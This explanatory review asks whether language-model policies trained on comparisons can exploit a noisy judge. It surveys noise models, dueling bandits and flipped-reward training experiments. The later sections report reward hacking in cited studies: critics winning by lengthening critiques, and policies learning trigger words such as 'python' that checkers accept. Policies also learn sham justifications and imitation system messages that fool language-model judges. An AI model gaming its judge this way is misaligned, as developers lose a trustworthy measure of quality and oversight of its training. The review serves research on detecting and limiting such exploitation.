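# Can a policy exploit the noise of the judge that compares its outputs?

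## What a noisy comparison judge is, and what exploiting it would mean

Developers train many language models on comparisons, in which a judge looks at two outputs and says which is better. In an example from *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a prompt asks for places to visit in Paris. The model writes two answers, one recommending Notre-Dame and the other advising the reader to avoid Paris and go to the countryside. The judge, a larger language model, picks one. Training then adjusts the first model's parameters slightly to make the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one, and moves on to the next prompt. In other systems the judge is a person.

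Judges make mistakes, and they guess when two answers look alike. Training treats mistaken and correct verdicts alike, so both change the model's parameters in the same way. This raises the question of whether a model can learn to win comparisons through the judge's errors and guesses without improving its outputs.

The model under training is the *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over outputs. *True quality* is how good an output is by the standard the designers care about, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a traveller would be glad of the advice. The judge measures true quality imperfectly. Theorists call the judge a *comparison oracle*, which *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) defines as a function that takes two options and returns +1 or −1. The answer depends on the options and on a random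 element that is redrawn at every call. The options can be single outputs or whole policies answering the same prompt.

A policy's *win rate* is the probability that the judge prefers its output to that of a stated opponent, averaged over prompts. The definition has to include the opponent because the same policy can beat a weak model nine times in ten and a strong one hardly ever. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation of a policy that can be based on comparison data without further assumptions. Their theorem concerns the judge's preferences, and comparison data alone cannot show whether those preferences follow true quality.

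*Tie* can mean a pair that the judge cannot tell apart or a pair of equal true quality. These can differ, because a judge may see no difference between a correct proof and a subtly broken one, or may reliably prefer one of two equally good summaries. Ties are common. When Guo and colleagues had people compare two versions of a model, the raters recorded ties on 21% to 36% of pairs, depending on the task. On summarisation, one version won 64% of the time, lost 8% and tied 29%. Its win rate is 64% if ties count as zero, 78% if they count as half a win, and 89% if they are excluded. An oracle that can only return +1 or −1 records every tie as a win for one of the two outputs.

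### Two formulas for a fallible judge

The standard model of a judge that sometimes errs is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have true qualities a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The better output wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 95% with a gap of 3, and 52.5%, close to chance, with a gap of 0.1. The formula also constrains how win probabilities relate to one another, though real judges need not satisfy this constraint. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then under the formula A must beat C with probability about 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5).

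The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a different route in 1927. The judge perceives each output's quality with an error,

perceived quality = true quality + error,

and picks whichever output seems better at that moment. Suppose that a is 1, b is 0, and the two errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The perceived gap then has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41, and A wins about 76% of the time. The units of quality differ between the two models, so nothing hangs on the distance between 73% and 76%.

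In both models, the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in true quality between the outputs. Chen and colleagues call such oracles *smooth*, because the probability of a correct verdict gradually approaches one half as the gap closes. They contrast these with *bounded-error* oracles, which are right with a fixed probability above one half however close the pair, and *exact* oracles, which never err on unequal pairs. Smooth oracles are more realistic for people and language models, which do worse on close calls. Chen and colleagues prove that smooth oracles' verdicts still reveal the gradient of the quality being compared, up to an unknown scale.

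### Three kinds of error

Suppose a judge compares two nearly equal answers about Paris and picks the slightly worse one, but might well pick the other if asked again. This error is *fresh noise*, which is drawn anew at every query and is independent of the outputs given their true quality. Thurstone's error term is fresh noise if the judge draws it anew each time. A language model that always returns the same verdict on the same input has no fresh noise, so it repeats any mistake each time it is given that input.

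Suppose the judge has the wrong year for the opening of the Eiffel Tower. It will make a *persistent error*, marking down the correct answer every time the same comparison comes up. A policy trained on the question often enough may learn the wrong year, but that won't help it on an unrelated prompt, such as one about tax law.

A judge's bias toward long answers is also persistent, and a policy can exploit it on every prompt. This is *triggerable error*, meaning persistent error that depends on a feature the policy can produce across many prompts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a single policy to act as both a solver and a critic that argues the solver's answer is wrong, with a language model as the judge. Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost all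 prompts.

A judge can have a persistent, widespread error that a policy cannot trigger. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) reports tests in which every judge favoured the first image when it saw a pair in only one order. This bias violates Chen and colleagues' definition, under which swapping the options must reverse the verdict. But an image generator does not control the order in which its images are shown, so it cannot learn to exploit the bias unless the training program always puts some recognisable kind of output first. Guo and colleagues remove the problem by querying the judge in both orders and averaging.

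*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for verifiers, which are programs or models that accept or reject one answer at a time. With random noise, the chance of an error depends only on the correct verdict and not otherwise on the prompt or the output, so the verifier's error rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors depend on what the output contains, so their rate can rise or fall as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. A systematic error rate measured before training therefore describes only the starting policy.

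### How comparisons train a policy

The most direct way to train a policy with such a judge is to use the win rate as the objective. The training program samples outputs from the policy, has the judge compare them with an opponent's, and raises the probability of outputs that win. The opponent can be a fixed model, the policy itself, or a second policy that is also learning. Kenton and colleagues tried a simple version in which the judge chose between two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other 0. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Guo and colleagues used in several experiments, is a closely related method. It trains the policy to favour winning outputs over losing ones more than the starting model does. Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO does not strictly optimise the win rate, because its own objective can improve without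 the win rate rising.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) extends the idea from pairs to groups. The policy writes K outputs to the same prompt, each output receives a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The reward can come from an answer checker, from a judge that scores each output alone, or from the share of its comparisons that an output wins. For example, if four outputs win three, two, one and none of their three comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are +0.5, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. The number of pairs grows quickly with group size, so *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) runs repeated knockout rounds instead of judging every pair, which takes 21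 judge calls per prompt rather than 28.

The average in that example is 0.5 whatever the four outputs are like, because every win is another output's loss. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the group's total is fixed under a reward of this form. However much the policy improves or declines, its average win rate against its own outputs stays the same. Measuring progress therefore requires an opponent from outside the group that does not change during training.

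The older route uses a *reward model*, a second model that scores each output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate it with a recorded comparison in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. Developers collect many such records and fit the reward model so that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, its scores make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to all of them would leave every predicted verdict unchanged. The policy then trains to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The original judge is no longer used at this stage, and a reward model that has overfitted to the judge's mistakes will keep repeating them.

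### The test for exploitation

*Exploitation* is a lasting rise in win rate that training produces without a matching rise in true quality. To detect it, we need a *gold evaluator*, a more trusted measure of quality that isn't used in training, such as an answer key in mathematics. We then test whether the win rate against a fixed opponent rises and stays up on retest while the gold evaluator's score does not rise with it.

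The baseline for the rise matters because every judge makes errors before training begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) accounts for this in its experiments on judges that accept or reject single answers. Every ten training steps, the policy answered 100 problems twice, and the researchers counted the outputs that the judge accepted but a hidden answer checker marked wrong. They declared exploitation when the share of such outputs following one pattern, such as a lone "{" in place of an answer, was at least five percentage points above its level at step 0 in two consecutive checks.

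Retesting a policy on new verdicts guards against mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose a policy is exactly as good as its opponent and the judge flips a fair coin. The policy will still score 55% or better over 200 comparisons about 9% of the time, so a researcher who saves the best-looking version of the policy will find such scores fairly easily. The advantage disappears on new verdicts, and the chance of two such scores in a row is below 1%. Persistent judge error and real improvement both survive any number of retests, and only the gold evaluator can separate them.

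Kenton and colleagues provide a clear positive case. They trained a policy on mathematics problems against a weaker judge and kept the correct answers out of training. The judge's reward kept rising while the share of correct final answers peaked and then fell. Egashira and colleagues track the same two quantities, which they call *verifier reward* and *oracle reward*.

Many results will be less clear because both measures rise but the win rate rises faster. If the gold evaluator shows a gain of half a unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, real improvement would predict a win rate of about 62% against the starting policy, so much of an 80% win rate would need another explanation. Few gold evaluators report on that scale, so deciding whether the two gains match takes some judgment. Gold evaluators also err. Lyu and colleagues' checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 answers, and the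 five disagreements were correct answers in the wrong format. A second language model is a weaker safeguard than an answer key. Guo and colleagues evaluated with a different model from the one that judged during training, to reduce the risk of rewarding exploitation, but two language models may well both favor longer outputs, so the human ratings in the same study are better evidence.

There are three competing views about when the test will come out positive. One is that noise only slows learning, because errors in either direction cancel over many comparisons and the policy eventually reaches the same result as it would with a perfect judge. Another is that a policy learns to exploit any judging error it can trigger, since a feature that wins undeserved comparisons earns reward just as quality does. The third is that winning comparisons is a different goal from improving, so a policy can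 do one without the other even when the judge makes no mistakes.

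## The view that random noise only slows learning

The case for this view starts from a short calculation. Suppose that a judge free of random error would prefer the policy's output with probability p, and that chance then reverses each verdict with probability e, whatever the two outputs contain. The policy can win because it deserves to and the verdict stands, which happens with probability (1 − e)p. It can also win because it deserves to lose and the verdict flips, which happens with probability e(1 − p). The observed win rate is the sum:

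observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If the judge's error rate e is below one half, the observed win rate rises with the true win rate p, so noisy verdicts rank policies against a common opponent in the same order as clean ones. The noise multiplies each win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.3, that factor is 0.4, so a policy that should win every comparison wins 70% of them, one that should lose every comparison wins 30%, and an evenly matched one still wins 50%. At e = 0.5 all policies win half the time and the verdicts carry no information, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

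Gradients shrink by the same factor. A small change to the policy's parameters that would raise p by one percentage point raises the observed win rate by 0.4 points. The change that would help most under a perfect judge still helps most under the noisy one.

Apart from luck, the policy cannot exploit this noise. Because e is the same for every output, it cannot find outputs that the judge is more likely to misjudge, so it can raise its win rate only by raising p. If the clean verdicts follow true quality, a lasting rise in win rate must come with a rise in true quality.

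### What the slowdown costs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent verdicts is likely to stray from its expected value. If a policy is as good as its opponent, the chance that its win rate over n comparisons is at least g above 50% is at most exp(−2ng²). With g = 0.05, that bound falls to 5% at n ≈ 600, so it takes about that many comparisons to tell a 55% win rate from an even match at 95% confidence.

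If e is 0.3, the 55% policy wins only 52% of its comparisons, g drops to 0.02, and the required number of comparisons rises to about 3,750, which is 6.25 times as many. The required number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², so it is 25 times as large at e = 0.4, or about 15,000 comparisons, and 100 times as large at e = 0.45. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and a normal approximation puts the requirement at e = 0 near 270 instead of 600, but the ratios hardly change.

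Learning from a judge that is right 55% of the time on every pair takes a great many verdicts, but enough of them will still show which policy is better.

### Finding the best of several options

A learner with more than two options also has to decide which pairs to compare. Yue, Broder and colleagues first formulated this task in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. Their example is a search engine with K built-in ranking methods, installed for a new customer. The engine mixes the results of two methods on one page, and the user's clicks show which method's results they preferred. Each method is an *arm*, a term from slot machines, and each comparison is a duel. Every arm has a fixed probability of beating each other arm, and the outcomes of duels are independent.

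The learner accumulates *regret* when it shows people inferior results. Let Δ(x) be the probability that the best arm beats arm x, minus one half. A duel between x and y adds Δ(x) + Δ(y) to the regret, so a learner that has settled on the best arm and duels it against itself adds no more.

Yue and colleagues' algorithm keeps one arm as its candidate and duels it against each remaining arm in turn. It discards an arm once the record shows with high confidence that the candidate is better. If an arm beats the candidate with the same confidence, that arm becomes the new candidate. The algorithm stops when one arm remains.

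Separating two arms with a gap of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² duels, again by Hoeffding's inequality. Each duel adds about Δ in regret, so the total is of order 1/Δ. Halving the gap quadruples the number of duels and halves the regret from each, so the total regret doubles. For T duels among K arms, Yue and colleagues prove an expected regret of order K log T / Δ, where Δ is now the gap between the two best arms, and a chance of at most 1/T of ending with the wrong arm. The natural logarithm of T grows much more slowly than T, rising only from 9.2 to 13.8 as T goes from ten thousand to a million, so the regret per duel shrinks towards zero.

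Later work weakened the assumptions and tightened the bounds. Yue and colleagues required that the arms have a consistent order from best to worst. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, assume only that one arm beats each of the others more than half the time, and their regret is of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the losing arms. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, bound the number of duels instead of the regret. Their method needs at most about log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ² duels, ignoring smaller factors, to name the best arm with error probability δ. It can need far fewer if the runner-up nearly ties with the best arm but loses clearly to some third arm, because that loss is enough to eliminate it.

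All of these results still hold with random flips, which multiply every gap by 1 − 2e and don't change which arm is best.

The theory assumes that the arms do not adapt to the judge. A ranking method stays the same after losing a duel, whereas training changes a policy in response to every verdict. A defender of the view could count every policy that training could reach as a separate arm with fixed win probabilities, although K would then be astronomically large. They could also reply that the probabilities need not be fixed. Saha and Gaillard's algorithm keeps its regret to order √(KT) even if an adversary sets new win probabilities before every duel, so its regret per duel also approaches zero as T grows.

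However, neither reply applies to true quality, because in all of these theorems the best arm is the one the judge's verdicts favour, even if another arm is truly better.

### Following a gradient with comparisons

Training a policy means searching a continuous space, so the learner needs to know which direction improves the policy more than which option on a list is best. Chen and colleagues show how much the learner can infer about that direction from the verdicts of exact, bounded-error and smooth judges.

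For a smooth judge, let x be the policy's current parameters and y a nearby setting. The judge prefers y with probability

1/2 + Φ(quality of y − quality of x),

where Φ is a smooth curve that passes through zero with a positive slope γ. The *comparison gradient* is the rate at which this probability changes as y moves away from x. By the chain rule it equals γ times the gradient of true quality, so it points in exactly the same direction. In the Bradley–Terry formula γ is 1/4. Random flips on top of the judge's own uncertainty would multiply γ by 1 − 2e and leave the direction alone.

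Chen and colleagues estimate this gradient by moving the parameters a distance h in a random direction and asking for one comparison between the old and new settings. They give the direction a plus sign if the new setting wins and a minus sign if it loses. The average of many such signed directions, suitably scaled, approaches the comparison gradient.

The step size h is hard to choose. A large step measures the slope of a chord instead of the slope at x, which gives an error of order h. A small step produces two nearly identical policies, so the verdict is almost a coin flip. With d parameters and s comparisons, the variance of the estimate is at most d²/(4h²s). To reduce the typical error to ε, h must be of order ε, and s must then be of order d²/ε⁴. Halving the error thus takes 16 times as many comparisons. If the curvature of the quality function also changes gradually, the required s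 falls to order d²/ε³. Chen and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can improve on these orders, even one that knows Φ.

Exact judges are much cheaper. Finding the direction of the gradient from their verdicts takes only about d log(1/ε) comparisons when every verdict concerns the same quality function. Bounded-error judges cost little more, because a majority vote over a moderate number of repeats makes them nearly exact. No fixed number of repeats does this for a smooth judge, whose accuracy sinks towards one half as the step shrinks. Most of the expense therefore comes from near-ties. (When each verdict concerns a single prompt, exact and bounded-error judges may fail to reveal even the direction in which average quality improves, a problem that belongs to the third view.)

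For a model with a billion parameters, d² is 10¹⁸. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) replaces d with k, the number of directions in parameter space that affect quality, which may be far smaller. The method takes a random step, makes one comparison, and keeps the new parameters if they win, so some of the steps it keeps are mistakes. If the judge is right with probability at least 1/2 + m on every pair, the average size of the gradient still falls to ε after on the order of k/(m²ε²) comparisons. For an otherwise perfect judge with random flips, m is 1/2 − e, so the number of comparisons again grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². If the judge is less reliable near ties, a version that uses repeated verdicts with confidence scores needs on the order of k²/ε⁴ comparisons.

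Both papers prove convergence to a policy that no small change would improve much. That policy may not be the best one, but even a perfect judge would guarantee no more for such objectives.

### Training runs with deliberately flipped rewards

The most closely related training experiments use checkers that accept or reject one answer at a time. The same algebra applies, but with two error rates instead of one. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference, J = TPR − FPR, replaces 1 − 2e. J equals 1 − 2e if the checker flips verdicts on correct and wrong answers at the same rate e.

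Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. For a single prompt, let w be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, average training follows

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The last two factors make learning slow on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. With J above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero nothing moves on average, and below zero wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", and they estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. That is milder than the fourfold cost that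 Hoeffding's bound would suggest, because the equation follows the average update and leaves out sampling luck.

The slowdown can grow as training continues. Late in training, w falls as 1/t² if the checker accepts every correct answer, but only as 1/t if it randomly rejects some of them. With these rejections, cutting the remaining errors tenfold multiplies the total training time by ten, rather than by about three.

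To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the unit-test results at random, separately for each answer, and ran every setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
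|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about final accuracy is harder to judge, because all the noisy runs with positive J were still behind the clean one when training stopped. Either slower progress towards the same accuracy or a lower ceiling would produce this gap, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves end.

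The two rows at J = 0.3 also differ, because false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. The equation accounts for this because GRPO divides by σ. On a prompt that the model gets right one time in eight, accepting 70% of wrong answers makes σ more than twice as large as rejecting 70% of correct ones does.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped the rewards for some of the questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Training collapsed when 50% were flipped.

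The score of 72% is weak evidence that the errors averaged out, because another experiment in the same paper came close to it without checking any answers. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", and accuracy peaked at 70.21%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from drawing out skills that the model already had, and a reward can do this even if it carries little information about which answers are correct. The collapse at 50% does show that not every reward works.

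Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems rather than mathematics, where earlier studies had reported conflicting effects of noise on Qwen models. They scored each answer by the share of unit tests it passed and redrew the noise every time a problem came up. When they flipped the results for a whole group of answers at once, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free run at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. With only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than these small differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

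Lv and colleagues argued that flipping the rewards of individual answers barely counts as noise and can only slow convergence. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, individual flips did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, whole-group flips lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while individual flips lowered it to 0.864. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses the adjusted rewards, so on average the update keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. Flipping individual answers also changes the group's standard deviation and creates differences between rewards that were equal. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the group provides no training signal whether its rewards are clean or all flipped, but flipping just one makes training reduce the probability of a correct solution.

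### Where random flips did more than slow training

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. The sharpest of the exceptions it lists is Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments with 30% of questions flipped. J was 0.4 there, so the theory predicts slow progress and no collapse.

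The model may be part of the explanation. Lv and colleagues found that it learned poorly even from clean rewards. In the Python experiments of Plesner and colleagues, the same model peaked at 0.658 with clean rewards but fell to 0.505 by the last checkpoint, and a run with 10% whole-group flips did no worse than the clean run. If training tends to break down, noise that slows it also gives it more time to break down. The equations don't cover such breakdowns because they assume small, stable updates.

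Gupta and Joshi's survey includes another exception, a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but no clipping, the usual cap on how far one update can shift an output's probability. Restoring the cap in a short test recovered about 6 points.

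Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with that penalty, noise does change where the policy ends up. Suppose that training maximises the win rate minus β times the distance from the starting model. Noise multiplies the part of the win rate that the policy can influence by 1 − 2e but doesn't change the penalty, which has the same effect as raising β to β/(1 − 2e). At e = 0.3 the penalty acts 2.5 times as strongly, and the policy settles closer to where it began, however long training runs. Rad and colleagues derive the same kind of compromise for GRPO. A developer who knows e can cancel the effect by lowering β. Without that correction, the policy improves less, but it isn't exploiting the noise, since its win rate stays low as well.

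### What carries over to pairs

The rule about direction also holds for a judge that compares two answers from the same policy. Suppose the judge gives the winner 1 and the loser 0, errs with probability e when exactly one answer is correct, and otherwise picks either answer with equal probability. If w is again the probability of a wrong answer, a correct answer earns w(1 − e) + (1 − w)/2 on average, and a wrong one earns (1 − w)e + w/2. The difference is (1 − 2e)/2 for every value of w, so correct answers keep an advantage whenever e is below one half. This advantage is half as large as under a checker with the same error rate, because some comparisons are between two correct answers or two wrong ones.

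Errors are also simpler when the judge compares pairs. A wrong verdict rejects the better answer and accepts the worse one at the same time, so the imbalance between the two rows at J = 0.3 cannot arise. In a group of two, a flipped verdict is also a whole-group flip, the milder kind of error in the experiments of Plesner and colleagues. In larger groups, it resembles a whole-group flip less closely because it changes the scores of only two outputs.

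The assumption of a constant error rate does not carry over so easily. A smooth judge does worse on close calls, and training tends to produce more of them. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, for example, GRPO gradually concentrates a policy on a single type of correct answer. Once the typical gap shrinks to 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the judge is right 52.5% of the time, and by the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule it needs 400 times as many comparisons as a perfect judge to rank such a pair. The slowdown therefore grows as the policy improves, and on any realistic budget it will look like a plateau.

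None of these flip experiments used a comparison judge. The researchers also drew the flips regardless of the answers' content, so the experiments leave out triggerable error, where the policy can change e.

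## The view that a policy learns any judging error it can trigger

A policy cannot exploit random flips in the judge's verdicts, because every output is equally likely to be affected. But if the judge's mistakes favour a feature that the policy can add to almost any answer, such as a confident closing sentence, they act as a reward for that feature. The training algorithm receives only the rewards, so it raises the probability of the outputs that earned more, whatever the reason. Collecting more verdicts averages out random errors but makes the reward for the feature more reliable.

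GRPO's arithmetic shows when such a feature will spread. Let q be the share of all outputs to a prompt that the judge accepts, and let a be the share it accepts among outputs with the feature. In the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, an output with the feature earns an adjusted reward of about

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

on average, which is positive whenever a is greater than q. If the judge accepts 20% of the policy's outputs overall but 60% of wrong answers with the confident sentence, those wrong answers earn an average of +1 and become more common. A correct answer that the judge always accepts earns +2, but adding a sentence is much easier to learn than solving harder problems.

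The main experiments on this view use judges that accept, reject or score one output at a time. The same mechanism applies to judges that compare pairs, although comparison can change which errors raise the reward and by how much. Suppose all answers are equally good, but the judge favors a certain feature. When only one answer in a pair has the feature, the judge picks that answer with probability 1/2 + b. When both or neither have it, the judge picks either answer with probability 1/2. If a share s of the policy's outputs have the feature, an output with it wins 1/2 + b(1 − s) of its comparisons on average, and an output without it wins 1/2 − bs. The difference is b for every value of s, so the feature keeps its advantage until all outputs have it.

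The feature can also outweigh a loss of quality: if the judge treats it as worth one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale and adding it lowers true quality by half a unit, the worse output wins 62% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite related evidence from preference-based reinforcement learning where, in some settings, errors that depended on features of the behaviour significantly harmed a method designed to withstand noisy labels.

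### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested the view on arithmetic, where they could add errors to an exact checker and follow the effects. Each problem was a sum such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a version of GRPO for 500 steps. At each step, each model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. With the exact checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

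Egashira and colleagues then repeated the training with faulty checkers. Some made random errors, and one rejected correct answers that used a common format for formulas. Others accepted wrong answers close to the right number, or any answer containing a particular word. After training, they measured accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
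| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the format error mostly caused *delay*, in which accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the clean result. Under the format error, the models learned to avoid the format that lowered their reward and then improved as usual. OLMo3-7B fits the term slightly less well, since it finished 13.5 points behind the clean result when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

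Accepting near misses led to a *plateau*, where accuracy rises and then stalls well below the clean result. By about step 50, the checker's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was close to 1. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so an answer of 80 scored as well as the correct 79.637, and GRPO had little to learn from.

The word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, but "python" caused *collapse*, in which accuracy eventually falls. A model that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem properly. Rewarding "python" trained the model to stop doing arithmetic, because a model that wrote the word tended to write a short program and then make up its output. In one example, it gave about −33.05 for the sum above.

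Egashira and colleagues measured this association by averaging the adjusted rewards that the exact checker would have given the outputs containing a phrase. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, each time with a checker that accepted anything containing a different three-word phrase. Among phrases that the model already used often, those associated with correct answers led to plateaus and those associated with wrong answers led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training. After training with the checker that accepted this phrase, the model repeated its instructions over and over and got 2% of problems right.

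Rarer phrases had less effect. Those associated with correct answers still spread, but those associated with wrong answers tended to die out. "Let me verify" initially appeared in 5.9% of outputs, and accuracy still reached 89%. This counts against the strongest form of the view, because the checker accepted every output that contained the phrase. This may be because the average reward q rises with accuracy, which shrinks the advantage of a guaranteed reward. A rare phrase may not spread far before that advantage is gone.

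The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, whereas accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by only a few points. A checker that accepted near misses only above the right number, or only below it, accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted both, but led to lower final accuracy, especially for OLMo3-7B. One-sided rewards probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

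Wrongful rejections did less harm, even in an extreme test where the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both then improved at arithmetic. This result may not hold when a judge compares two outputs, because wrongly rejecting one means wrongly accepting the other.

Occasional accurate rewards helped. With the exact checker used at one step in ten, learning was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required using the checker at one step in two. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

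The main outcomes recurred across three random seeds and in a shorter experiment with OLMo3-32B. They are good evidence of what a judging error the policy can trigger can do, but weaker evidence about real judges, whose errors are more complicated and less consistent than a rule about one word.

### Which errors a policy finds

A language-model judge may have many triggerable errors, and a policy need not find them all. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which one it would exploit first. Their predictor, *exposure*, is the number of undeserved rewards that a pattern can expect to earn at each step when training begins:

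exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The judges were language models that checked the policy's answer against a reference answer. They tested 14 kinds of worthless output, including unsupported claims of correctness, text imitating a system message, and openings with no solution after them. The six judges they measured were at least 93% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, yet some accepted certain worthless patterns on most problems.

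The policy produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with all 14 patterns mixed in, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They varied which patterns appeared at the higher rates and calculated every exposure before GRPO began.

The policy exploited a judging error in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

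In other runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, chosen so that ranking them by exposure would give a different order from ranking them by one of its two factors. In one of these runs, the policy produced 256 outputs per step. One pattern was a claim that an advanced method had confirmed the answer, and the other was a claim of correctness with a sham justification.

| Pattern | Share of outputs | Accepted by judge | Exposure |
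|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of an advanced method | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 |
| Sham justification | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 |

The policy produced the other pattern more than three times as often as the sham justification and exploited it by step 60, although someone who audited only the judge would have worried most about the sham justification. Another run with the same judge paired the sham justification with an imitation system message. The policy produced the system message slightly more often (1.87% against 1.40%), but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time. This time the sham justification had the higher exposure, 3.2 against 1.4, and the policy exploited it first. In all six runs of this kind, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

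Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time until the policy exploited it, as expected if the policy must be rewarded for a pattern a certain number of times before exploiting it. In the main runs, the policy had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times for each exploited pattern by the time it began exploiting it. It exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 training steps.

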